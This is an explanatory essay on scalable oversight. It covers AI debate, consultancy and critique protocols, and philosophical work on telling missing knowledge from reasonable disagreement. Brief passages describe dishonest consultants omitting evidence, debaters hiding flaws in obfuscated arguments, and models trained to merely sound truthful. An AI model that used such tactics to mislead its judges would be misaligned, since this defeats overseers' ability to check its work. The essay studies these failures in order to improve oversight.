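# Telling missing knowledge apart from reasonable disagreement in AI debate and critique

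## Debate, critique and the two kinds of disagreement

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do, or could not check, without help. It matters because much AI training relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that would score well. If those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

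Several proposed remedies have AI help with the checking by producing disagreement. Two models argue for opposing answers, or one model looks for faults in another's work, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. How the overseer should interpret the disagreement depends on its cause. Someone may lack a fact, in which case learning it will settle the matter. Or the parties may know everything relevant, have thought about it competently, and still differ, in which case a judge who names a winner claims more than anyone knows. The two cases can look alike to the judge.

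### Who argues and who decides

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method. Two AI agents each answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. After training, the model can answer questions without an opponent.

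In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska because they lacked one fact. So the debate continues until an agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier.

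Experimenters usually alter these rules by assigning each debater a side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares assigned sides with "open" versions, in which a model argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the same model argued both sides of every debate, so the debater with the false statement had to argue against what it knew. This kind of disagreement is not evidence that two views exist, and the knowledge in question is the judge's.

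The judge is a person, or a weaker model standing in for one. In Michael and colleagues' protocol, the judge starts by assigning a probability to each answer, then questions the debaters between their turns, revises the probabilities and decides when to stop. Suppose the question is whether the captain in a story knew that the ship was leaking, and the judge gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent. The judge asks the debater arguing for "yes" to quote a line that supports it. The debater quotes the captain's order to man the pumps, and the judge raises the probability to 80 percent.

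In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the experimenters assign it the wrong answer half of the time. It might quote the same order about the pumps. If the judge then asks whether the captain gave the order before or after the ship sailed, and the truth would weaken the consultant's case, the consultant can quote some other line, and nobody is there to supply the page it left out. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one non-expert faces one expert who may be arguing for a falsehood.

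A critic looks for faults in someone else's answer and need not offer a rival one. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by starting from critique. If people cannot judge an answer, a system can be trained to point out its flaws, and if they cannot judge those criticisms, a system can point out flaws in the criticisms too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* studies a proposer who defends an answer against a critic, and also a shorter format without rebuttals, in which the proposer answers, the critic critiques, and the judge decides. For example, a proposer might submit a program that averages a list of numbers. The critic objects that the program divides by zero when the list is empty, and the judge runs it on an empty list to check.

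With an assistant, there is often no separate judge. For example, a user plans to visit a museum on Monday, and the assistant replies that the museum closes on Mondays. The user answers that this Monday is a holiday and the museum has announced special hours. In this case the assistant lacked a fact, but it could just as easily have been the user. Users also know what they want better than any assistant does, though imperfectly. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael notes that people's instructions don't fully capture what they want, and that people are often wrong about what they want.

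### Why a lie should lose

Debate relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical matter, but they also give a reason to expect it, from which we can tell what kind of question debate suits.

Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. Subtracting that from her total gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one half-count must also be false, whatever number she gives, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a false part. After n halvings, a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number, which the judge checks. If Alice's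 original total is true, Bob has no winning reply.

The general version borrows from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The judge becomes a fast procedure H that returns true or false. Alone, H can answer a question q only if it can decide H(q) directly. With one agent who offers supporting material x, it can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which means that H accepts some x. With an opponent who may reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that H accepts some x whatever the reply. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and do not expect trained models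 to solve every problem in PSPACE.

This reasoning about debate assumes that the question has a right answer. H returns one bit. Alice's total is true or false before the debate starts, and if it is false, at least one of its parts must also be false, so Bob has an error to find. When both answers are defensible, there is no lie to refute. Narrowing the dispute may then lead to a consideration that two people weigh differently, and no judge can check those weights the way one checks whether a number is prime. The holiday question has a best answer for the judge because Irving and colleagues assume the judge can rank any two destinations. They also allow for a judge who cannot. In that case, Alice may argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob must then find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

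Experiments have mostly used questions with known answers because, as Carro and colleagues explain, without a ground truth a shift in the judge's opinion would not show that the judgment had improved. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its definitions that a correct answer exists and that one of the two disputing models starts out with it. Using such questions is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it cannot show whether a judge would notice that a question has no single answer.

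In the same talk, Julian Michael rejects the argument that a truthful model could simply report the right answer to questions of value. Overseers can share norms for what counts as truthful, but the people an AI serves value different things, and nobody yet has a good training signal for what they would want on reflection.

### Missing knowledge and reasonable disagreement

Missing knowledge means a party lacks a fact, piece of evidence or step of reasoning that would change its view. For example, suppose Ana, a doctor, says a patient can take penicillin, and her colleague Ben disagrees because the chart records an allergy. Ana has not read the chart, and she changes the prescription when she does.

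In a reasonable disagreement, the parties differ even though each has the relevant evidence, has considered it competently and has made no detectable error. For example, Ana and Ben have both read the patient's chart and agree that surgery offers a better chance of full recovery but a higher risk of death. Ana would operate, and Ben would continue with the drugs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Disagreement* (2018) describes a similar case, in which a doctor's colleagues lean different ways on surgery but all call it a close decision. The doctor can suspend judgment about which treatment is best, but as long as she keeps deliberating, she is deciding against surgery for the time being. So people still have to choose how to act even when they recognise a disagreement as reasonable.

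The subject of a dispute does not by itself show whether the two sides lack knowledge or reasonably disagree. Kelly (2006) opens *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* with controversies that include how much Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan was motivated by a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union, and whether the decision was morally justified. Truman's motives are a matter of fact, yet historians who have read the same papers can disagree about them. A newly discovered diary might settle the question of his motives but would not by itself settle the moral one, though many people who argue about the morality of the bombing also lack facts.

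The word "detectable" matters in the definition because no overseer can rule out an error that nobody has found. The label "reasonable" therefore has to stay open to revision. Philosophers also dispute whether people who have shared all their evidence can still reasonably hold opposite beliefs. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman asks what people can sensibly mean by the tolerant remark that "reasonable people can disagree".

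### Causes that pass for either kind

Some disagreements come from a slip in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two students with equal records in mathematics who often get different answers to the same homework problem. When they do, at least one of them has miscalculated, but an overseer who looked only at their ability and evidence might call the disagreement reasonable, since both have the whole problem. Slips can be hard to tell apart from missing knowledge. A student who recognises the mistake as soon as someone points to the line has slipped, while one who first needs to learn the rule was missing knowledge.

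A verbal dispute disappears once the parties use their words in the same sense. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, defines it as a dispute over a sentence that arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. In his example, taken from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it. The onlookers already know what the man and the squirrel did, so more evidence cannot help them, but once they separate the two senses they have nothing left to disagree about.

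People may disagree because the task itself is underspecified, a problem that data labellers for AI training meet constantly. Told to mark places and organisations in a text that begins "Berlin decided", one labeller marks Berlin as a place and another marks it as an organisation. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same! (2026)* traces the difference to guidelines that never covered a city's name used for a government. The paper contrasts this with a case of missing knowledge, in which a text contains a reclaimed slur and the instructions may be clear, but the labeller needs to know who wrote it.

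*Data Annotation as Measurement (2026)* draws this contrast with four definitions. Ambiguity means that the instructions do not determine the label, and impossibility means that the data do not. Error means that the labeller did not follow the instructions, and subjectivity means that the label depends on the labeller's own values or beliefs. *Beyond Consensus (2026)* reviews earlier schemes, including a similar one by Sandri and colleagues that lists sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If the instructions are vague, for example, retraining a careful labeller will not help.

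A party may also know the decisive fact and dishonestly deny it or leave it out, as a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has reason to do. Supplying the fact does not change what such a party argues, and its persistence can be mistaken for a considered view.

### Where the knowledge is missing

If a debater lacks the fact, an opponent can supply it, as Bob did with the expedited passport. If only the judge lacks it, one of the debaters has to convey it in a form the judge can rely on. Irving and colleagues give the limiting case, in which nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed because the coin is never on view.

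Sometimes no one involved has the missing knowledge, and arguing may not produce it. The missing piece can be the location of an error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a flawed case and the opponent can only guess where the flaw is. Historians without Truman's diary are in a similar position. When people have shared everything they know and still differ, their disagreement looks reasonable, and it may be, given the evidence they have. But a fact would still settle the question, so the overseer should say what is missing and, where possible, send someone to look for it.

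The judge's disadvantage takes two forms. Under information asymmetry, the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the debaters read a whole short story, while the judge sees only the excerpts they quote. Under capability asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters reason about it better than the judge. Kenton and colleagues test this with mathematics and logic problems that have no hidden text. In 2018 few AI systems could outthink a human judge, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters more information than the judge as a stand-in for better reasoning. Jiang and colleagues call this a poor proxy, because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated for that judge to follow.

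A judge who hasn't seen part of the text can ask for a quotation. If the judge has read all of it but can't follow a step in the argument, they need an explanation, and may have to take part of it on trust. This second judge is probably also more likely to call the disagreement reasonable, rather than a result of missing knowledge, because they have seen all the evidence and nothing seems to be missing.

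### Right and wrong labels

For any disagreement that belongs to one of the two main kinds, an overseer can go right or wrong in these ways:

| True cause | Overseer calls it missing knowledge | Overseer calls it reasonable disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Correct: find the fact and supply it | Mistaken: the question stays open although a fact would settle it |
| Reasonable disagreement | Mistaken: the overseer declares a winner, or keeps searching for a fact that does not exist | Correct: set out both positions and what divides them |

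Treating missing knowledge as reasonable disagreement means giving up on a question that has an answer, as if Ana and Ben agreed to differ about penicillin without reading the chart. The opposite mistake is to treat a defensible view as ignorance, such as marking Ben wrong about the surgery when he has overlooked nothing. When the verdict is used in training, a model learns from a mistaken judgment as readily as from a sound one.

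## What makes a disagreement reasonable

To say that he has overlooked nothing about the surgery, an overseer needs a standard for whether Ben has the evidence, has considered it competently and has made no error. Philosophers have written about all three, usually from the point of view of someone who learns that an intelligent friend disagrees. Their answers are also relevant to a judge, though a judge is outside the dispute and often knows less than either party.

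### Epistemic peers

Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well placed to answer it. Kelly requires that they be equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. How equal they must be depends on the context, much as it does when we call two people the same height, and perhaps nobody has a peer by a strict enough standard.

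The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a longer list of factors from Bryan Frances: ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose two accountants disagree about whether a firm is solvent. One has twenty years' experience but spent ten minutes on the books, while the other qualified last year and spent a week on them. They might be peers on this question. But an overseer would do better to give the experienced accountant a week with the books than to work out whether the two advantages balance.

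A disagreement between peers is reasonable only if both are good at the kind of question they disagree about, since two people who know nothing about accounting are also peers. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether they are good at it. Alvin Goldman suggested five things a novice can look at when experts disagree: the arguments they give, whether other experts side with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Track records are the easiest for a novice to use, because checking them doesn't require following any of the arguments. But a track record exists only where earlier questions of the same kind have had a clear answer, so it helps with weather forecasts and hardly at all with ethics.

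### Whether peers should hold their ground

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. In past disagreements, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired or felt unusually sure this time, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen argues that each should now be about as confident in the friend's figure as in their own. He thinks the same holds when the answer takes more than plain calculation. If two forecasters with the same data, training and past accuracy put the chance of rain at 55 and 45 percent, each should move towards the other's estimate.

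Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. His argument uses a horse race. Two friends who are equally good at judging races watch the finish, and one becomes confident that Horse A won while the other becomes confident that Horse B did. Suppose the first could reasonably remain 70 percent sure of being right. Then she would have some evidence that she is the better judge, since she probably got this race right and her friend probably got it wrong. After enough such races, she could conclude that she is a much better judge without ever having checked a result, which Elga finds absurd.

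Elga admits that the rule appears to have unwelcome consequences. It seems to require people whose well-informed friends are divided over politics or philosophy to give up their convictions, though he argues that it does not. Someone with 99 peers would also have to treat her own careful thinking as only one opinion in a hundred.

Kelly rejects the rule. He agrees that nothing distinguishes two peers before they look at the evidence, but afterwards one may have judged it better than the other, which is a relevant difference. Two chess players of equal strength don't always draw. Similarly, I can think you have misjudged the evidence this time without thinking I am better at judging evidence in general.

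He adds an argument about the evidence two people have after they discuss their disagreement. Suppose a body of evidence E supports a hypothesis H. You believe H, while I misjudge E and believe H is false. Once we tell each other our views, we each have E, plus the facts that you believe H because of E and that I reject H because of E. If our opinions count equally, they cancel out. That leaves E, which still supports H, so you can keep your belief and I should change mine.

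According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kelly had given up this argument by 2010. He now held that two opposed opinions together favour suspending judgement and give both parties reason to move some way towards the middle, but that the original evidence still counts. Suppose that evidence supports only 30 percent confidence in a hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 70 and 90 percent. If they split the difference, they end up at 80. It would be strange if 80 became reasonable just because they had talked. Defenders of equal weight reply that a competent colleague's opinion is evidence even when it misleads, as when a logician trusts a flawed proof because a good colleague has checked it.

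Neither side in this dispute makes it reasonable for both peers to stay confident. If Christensen and Elga are right, two peers who know that they disagree should both lose confidence. On Kelly's earlier view, the peer who read the evidence correctly is normally the reasonable one, and the other is unreasonable, however careful and sincere. So a judge has good reason to read the evidence, if able, before declaring the parties evenly matched. Without reading it, the judge knows only that two qualified people disagree and has no basis for favoring either.

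There also has to be a limit on how much weight other people's opinions get, or uninformed opinions will count too. Defenders of equal weight let you discount a peer's opinion only for reasons independent of the dispute. At the restaurant, you could discount her answer because she has had too much wine, but not because she got $45. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kelly's later work tests this requirement with a Holocaust denier who is grossly ignorant of the evidence. If you must set aside everything you know about the Holocaust before you assess him, you may have little reason left to discount his opinion.

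A judge can partly assess a denier by asking him to account for the documents and the testimony. If he has never heard of them, he is not a peer, and the judge has learned this without taking a side. A denier who knows them all and calls them forgeries is harder to assess. The judge then has to use the evidence itself, which makes the demand for independence look too strict.

Jennifer Lackey makes a similar point with the example of a colleague who says that two and two do not make four. She argues that the better justified your belief was before the disagreement, the less you need to revise it. Christensen offers a counterexample in which I am almost certain that your ticket in a million-ticket lottery has lost, and I compare the numbers and find no match. You compare them too and say that you have won. Even though my belief was very well justified beforehand, I should not conclude that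 you misread the numbers.

### Whether evidence permits more than one answer

A more basic dispute about evidence underlies these arguments. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. Permissivists think it can justify more than one, so two people might share all their evidence, reason correctly and still disagree.

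Christensen gives a sympathetic example of permissivism before he argues against it. Two doctors have examined the same patient and read the same literature. Theory A explains the symptoms more simply, but theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and is 65 percent confident in A, while the other cares more about fit and is only 35 percent confident in A. Simplicity and fit are both good reasons to believe a theory, and there is no obvious rule for weighing one against the other, so both doctors seem entirely rational.

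Suppose that the treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks that the first doctor cannot admit that the evidence supports her colleague's 35 percent just as well as her own 65 and then order the treatment anyway. He argues that she has reason to call her colleague's way of weighing the two considerations equally rational only if it generally leads to equally accurate beliefs, and in that case she has no reason to expect her own belief to be more accurate here. A permissivist might reply that each doctor is entitled to judge accuracy by her own weighting. But then the first doctor no longer seems to be treating her colleague's weighting as equally good.

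Christensen points out that when evidence is thin, the one rational attitude that Uniqueness allows might be a range, such as 40 to 70 percent, rather than an exact figure. Two people with the same evidence should then both be unsure across the whole range, so one can't choose 40 and the other 70. The thesis remains in dispute, with Roger White among its defenders and Gideon Rosen among its critics. Some philosophers, including Christensen, have argued that giving weight to a peer's opinion makes sense even without Uniqueness.

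If uniqueness holds, a factual disagreement that persists after both sides have shared all their evidence means that someone has erred. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, have shared all their evidence about a patient's rash. Ana believes that a drug caused it, and Ben believes that it did not. The evidence justifies at most one of belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, so at least one of them holds an unjustified belief. If the evidence calls for suspended judgement, both do.

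An overseer cannot learn from this conclusion who erred, or whether anyone will ever find the error. The doctor who reasoned badly may still be right about the rash, because bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion by luck and even good evidence can be misleading. As Kelly observes, Aumann's theorem on agreement covers only people who would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, so an overseer cannot always rely on it to produce agreement.

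The argument also holds only if both people have the same evidence. Peter van Inwagen has suggested that a person may have an insight they cannot communicate, in which case discussion would not equalise the evidence. Feldman replies that either person may have such an insight. Suppose that you and I look out of a window, and I seem to see the dean standing in the quad while you seem to see nobody. Neither of us can share the experience, yet we should both become less sure. An overseer should also be cautious because anyone can claim a private insight, but a surgeon's feel for diseased tissue deserves some trust if it has often proved right.

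If permissivism is true, people who have shared everything may still differ about a fact without any error. The definition of reasonable disagreement rules out only detectable errors, so it covers both this case and cases where there is an error nobody has found.

### When the frameworks clash

Christensen's doctors agree that simplicity and fit both count. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin considers people who agree on much less.

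Fogelin begins with a quarrel about shopping. One person wants to pick up the fish last, while the other wants to leave the ice cream until last so that it doesn't melt. These reasons work because both people know the local shops and prefer fresh fish to rotten fish, though neither mentions this. Fogelin calls an exchange "normal" when people share such beliefs and preferences and a way to settle their differences. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look in the record book.

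He argues that to give people a reason, you must appeal to something they accept. Even calling someone pig-headed does this, since it means they are resisting a reason that ought to count by their own standards. As people share less background, they have less to appeal to, and when they share none, argument becomes impossible. In a deep disagreement, the parties' "framework propositions" clash. These are commitments that people argue within and do not normally argue for.

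Affirmative action quotas are one of his two main examples. Opponents object that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters can accept all of this and reply that prejudice was directed at a group, so the claim belongs to the group. The two sides differ over whether groups can have moral claims or only individuals can, so they could agree on every statistic and still disagree about quotas.

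Fogelin uses his other example, abortion, to explain why bringing the frameworks into the open and arguing about them may not settle a disagreement. Behind the proposition that a fetus is a person, he says, there is usually a system of beliefs, models and ways of acting that support one another. He concludes that some disagreements have no rational resolution, and that the parties can only fall back on persuasion.

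In *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Henderson (2020) separates two readings of this argument. On the first, framework propositions are a special kind of claim that rational argument cannot reach. On the second, the parties have too little common ground to argue from. In *What are Deep Disagreements?*, Arroyo (2024) draws a similar line between beliefs that nobody could justify or refute and beliefs for which people have reasons that the other side won't accept. He thinks Fogelin conflated the two without noticing.

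Henderson sets out Feldman's reply to the reading about framework propositions. Feldman grants that these propositions are difficult to argue about but denies that they are beyond assessment. On his view, if you have no good argument for your framework over a rival one, you should suspend judgement, and if your opponent does the same, you no longer disagree. Feldman counts the disagreement as rationally resolved, even though the issue remains open.

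Henderson thinks this is too easy. Two people could suspend judgement as soon as they discovered they disagreed, before either had offered an argument, and they would then agree only that the claim is either true or false. People who have to decide whether to adopt a quota want more than that. Feldman's reply also does not address the common-ground reading, because it does not show how people with little in common could argue their way to a shared answer.

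Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, challenges that second reading. In his view, people reach shared beliefs by arguing and need not start with them. They can uncover hidden strengths in their own view and hidden weaknesses in the other, and revise both as they argue. He thinks the two sides of the dispute over quotas might negotiate a position they can accept for now, and perhaps settle the matter later.

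Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, doubts that argument can show someone a weakness in her view when the disagreement is truly deep. To show Jill such a weakness, Jack needs premises. If Jill already accepts them, the two had common ground all along. If she rejects them, the argument fails. If she accepts them as soon as she hears them, Davson-Galle says that this is not persuasion by argument, but more like opening a blind so that someone can see that it is raining. He has a point about argument, but if hearing the premises is enough to change Jill's mind, she was missing knowledge. Davson-Galle also thinks that disagreement over a single proposition can be deep, without a whole system of belief behind it.

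Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, also answers the common-ground reading, but gives a different account of what people must share. Besides enough language to understand each other, they need only certain commitments about how to argue. They must be willing to examine a belief when someone challenges it, respond to reasons, let the other side speak and be sincere. They must also be able to identify what they disagree about. They don't need to start with the same knowledge, because they can supply it as they argue. For example, a palaeobiologist can explain to a layperson the few facts her argument depends on without teaching him the whole field. Someone who has found errors in the publisher's other books can challenge even the baseball record book.

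Phillips concedes that these commitments become harder to keep as people's beliefs move further apart. Two doctors with opposed views on medical ethics might need hours to examine them but have only minutes. Henderson notes that Fogelin often writes as if the problem were a matter of degree. The replies cast doubt on whether any disagreement is beyond argument in principle, but they give little reason to expect that people who share very little will resolve their disagreements quickly.

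People can misuse the label "deep" by claiming a clash of frameworks to avoid looking at the evidence. Fogelin's account offers some protection, because it doesn't count a disagreement as deep just because it is heated or because someone is too stubborn to resolve it. A deep disagreement persists after both sides have answered ordinary criticism, and even if they agree on the facts. Suppose a resident says she opposes a lower speed limit because it restricts freedom, but she also believes that lower limits save no lives. If accident figures would change her vote, she was missing a fact, whatever she believes about freedom.

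People who reject both the facts and the framework are harder to assess. Fogelin quotes Wittgenstein on people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. They may not accept a physicist's reasons, but if they ask the oracle whether it will rain tomorrow, everyone can check the answer the next day.

### Attitudes and tastes

Fogelin adds in a note that deep disagreements can also come from different preferences. Charles Stevenson had already put preferences at the centre of moral argument in *Ethics and Language* (1944). People disagree in belief when they have opposed views of the facts, as when two doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when they want incompatible things. For example, two friends planning dinner together may disagree because one wants a restaurant with music and the other does not.

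Stevenson thought that moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. Suppose that a union wants higher wages and the company opposes them. They disagree in attitude, but they may also disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen. If the company would agree to a raise once it accepted the union's figures, evidence could end both disagreements. If it would still refuse, Stevenson thought that only persuasion, rather than more evidence, could end the disagreement in attitude. Moral realists object that there is also a fact about whether the raise would be fair, so one side may still be mistaken after everyone has agreed on the figures.

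Calling a disagreement a difference of values can hide a factual mistake. Suppose Ben preferred drugs to surgery only because he thought one patient in five dies in the operation, when the true figure is one in fifty. The correct figure would change his mind, even though his caution might sound like an attitude to risk. A colleague could test whether the disagreement is about facts by asking Ben what he would recommend if the risk were much lower.

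The idea that nobody is wrong in a disagreement is most plausible when the subject is taste. Ana says that liquorice is delicious, and Ben says that it isn't. Max Kölbel's 2004 paper *Faultless Disagreement* describes such a case as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Philosophers dispute whether this is possible. Some say Ana means only that liquorice is delicious to her, so she and Ben don't contradict each other. Relativists say they do contradict each other, but that her claim is true by her standard of taste and false by his. Others say one of them must be wrong.

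The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of peers covers questions that have a factual answer, or that the parties can reasonably think have one, so it leaves out taste. A judge asked whether liquorice tastes good can see without a theory of taste that more evidence about liquorice is unlikely to help. But everyday words often mix taste with fact. If Ana calls some wild mushrooms good and Ben knows that they are poisonous, she can't defend her claim by saying that tastes differ.

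### The burdens of judgement

Most political disputes mix facts, values and predictions, so no single fact or preference explains the disagreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked why people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree on political questions. He called his explanations the burdens of judgement.

The evidence may conflict and be hard to assess. People may agree on which considerations matter and still weigh them differently. Their concepts are vague and leave hard cases to interpretation. Their life experiences vary widely in a modern society and affect how they assess evidence and rank values. Both sides may have considerations of quite different kinds, with no obvious way to add them up. And since no society has room for every value, people must choose between things they cherish.

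Rawls concluded from this that reasonable people who recognise the burdens will not use state power to impose their own religion or philosophy on one another. He did not say that they should doubt their beliefs, though Christensen's argument would suggest they should if they regard each other as peers. The burdens don't refute uniqueness, because on a question of fact they might only explain why careful people make errors that nobody can find.

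Rawls excluded disagreements that come from prejudice, self-interest or wilful blindness. But anyone can claim that the evidence is complicated, even when it isn't. Tobacco companies kept describing the link between smoking and cancer as unsettled long after the evidence was clear. Someone who appeals to the burdens of judgment should be able to say which pieces of evidence conflict, or which considerations are hard to weigh.

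### What a judge can check

A judge can test a claim of reasonable disagreement against six conditions, some of them contested:

1. Each party has the relevant evidence and can state the other side's best case. Philosophers disagree about whether private evidence, such as an insight that someone cannot put into words, can excuse a gap.
2. Each party is competent on this kind of question, has spent enough time on it and has no bias that would explain the answer. It is contested whether a judge may treat the answer itself as a sign of incompetence.
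3. Nobody has found a slip in either party's reasoning, and both use the key words in the same sense. This is uncontested, but it cannot show that no error exists.
4. Each party answers challenges, responds to reasons and argues sincerely. A debater with an assigned side may fail this from the start. Phillips thinks that such commitments make argument possible even about frameworks, which Fogelin denies.
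5. The parties can name the weighting, principle or preference that divides them, and correcting their factual beliefs would not remove the difference. On questions of value this is often enough. On questions of fact it is contested, because if uniqueness is true, at least one of them has still made an error.
6. Each party has become less confident on learning that a peer disagrees. Christensen and Elga would require this, but Kelly, at least in his earlier work, would not.

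## Finding the exact point in dispute

Two people who disagree about whether a drug works may have read different trials, or they may only mean different things by "works". A judge has to know which claim they are disputing before deciding whether either of them lacks evidence. It makes sense to start by asking what each person means by "works", since that takes only a few questions and they might otherwise look for evidence about different things.

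### Barring the disputed word

Chalmers proposes a test called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that states part of their original disagreement. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably wholly verbal. For example, two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything they can say without the word "planet".

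Suppose Ana and Ben are doctors, and Ana says that a cancer drug worked for a patient who has since died, while Ben says it didn't. A judge bars the word "worked" and obvious synonyms such as "effective", then asks what happened to the tumour. Both doctors say it shrank by half. Asked whether the patient lived longer than she would have without the drug, both say no. If they agree on every question like this, they don't disagree about the patient. Ana says a drug worked if it shrank the tumour, and Ben says so only if it extended the patient's life. But if Ana thinks the drug gave the patient three more months and Ben thinks it gave her none, they disagree about something that the records of similar patients could help to settle.

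The new sentence has to be part of the old dispute. As a rough test, Chalmers asks what would follow if the parties agreed about it. Perhaps both doctors would say that the drug worked if they agreed that the patient had lived longer, and that it hadn't if they agreed that she had not. Her survival is then part of their dispute. They may also disagree about whether the drug costs too much, but agreeing about that would not change what either says about whether it worked.

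When the parties can define the word, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own label. "Worked₁" could mean that the drug shrank the tumour, and "worked₂" that it extended the patient's life. The doctors may agree that the drug worked₁ and did not work₂, yet still have a real disagreement, which the ambiguous word had obscured, about whether working₁ is reason enough to give it to the next patient. They could also keep arguing about which label captures what "worked" really means, but on Chalmers's view the answer makes no difference to any fact about the patient.

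A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another. Chalmers gives the example of philosophers who argue about whether free will is compatible with determinism. Some pairs disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in a determined world, while others agree about that and differ only over what to call "free will". So a judge can't rely on a list of verbal questions and has to test each pair. Agreement can be verbal too, as when two reviewers both call a model safe but one of them means only that it refuses dangerous requests.

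Barring words can also hide a real disagreement. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people barred from using it could no longer say what they disagreed about, though they might still disagree. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks it is rare in English, where it affects only words for especially basic concepts. If a judge bars "wrong", "ought" and "fair" and the parties can then no longer state a disagreement, the judge should not conclude that they agree.

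Sometimes a judge can't set the disputed word aside because a rule contains it. Two moderators may agree about what a user posted and still have to decide whether it counts as harassment under the site's policy. If the policy defines harassment, a moderator who hasn't read the definition is missing knowledge about the policy rather than the post. Chalmers describes a similar version of the squirrel dispute, in which both onlookers use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. If the community has one meaning, at least one of them is wrong about the language, and a study of usage could show who.

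### Looking for a crux

A disagreement that isn't just about words can still be too broad to examine. Double crux, a technique that appeared on the online forum LessWrong in 2016, is a way for two people to narrow it. Each looks for a belief so important to their position that they would change their mind if they gave it up. If both positions depend on the same question, and the two people disagree about the answer, that question is a double crux and they can argue about it instead.

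Suppose two councillors disagree about closing a shopping street to cars. Rosa supports the closure because she thinks the shops' takings would rise, and Tom opposes it because he thinks they would fall. Each would switch sides if they changed their mind about takings, so they can look at what happened to takings in towns that closed similar streets. A double crux like this one passes Chalmers's test for a replacement sentence, because agreeing on it either way would end the original dispute.

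But if Rosa mainly wants cleaner air, she might close the street even if the shops lost money. Takings are then a crux for Tom but not for her. The dispute would end if figures showed that takings rise, but not if they showed that takings fall. So a judge should ask each party what they would conclude from either result.

People are sometimes wrong about what would change their minds. Tom may name takings as his crux, see the figures, and discover that he has another objection. Someone with a dozen modest reasons may have no crux, because losing any one would leave the other eleven. In that case the judge has to examine the reasons together, and a protocol that demands a single crux may push the person into naming one that isn't decisive.

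A disagreement can also be large without being a crux for the decision at hand. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded what he expected to be a debate between the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed mainly over the chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. But both thought even the lower figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan, so settling the forecast would not have changed either man's view on whether one was needed.

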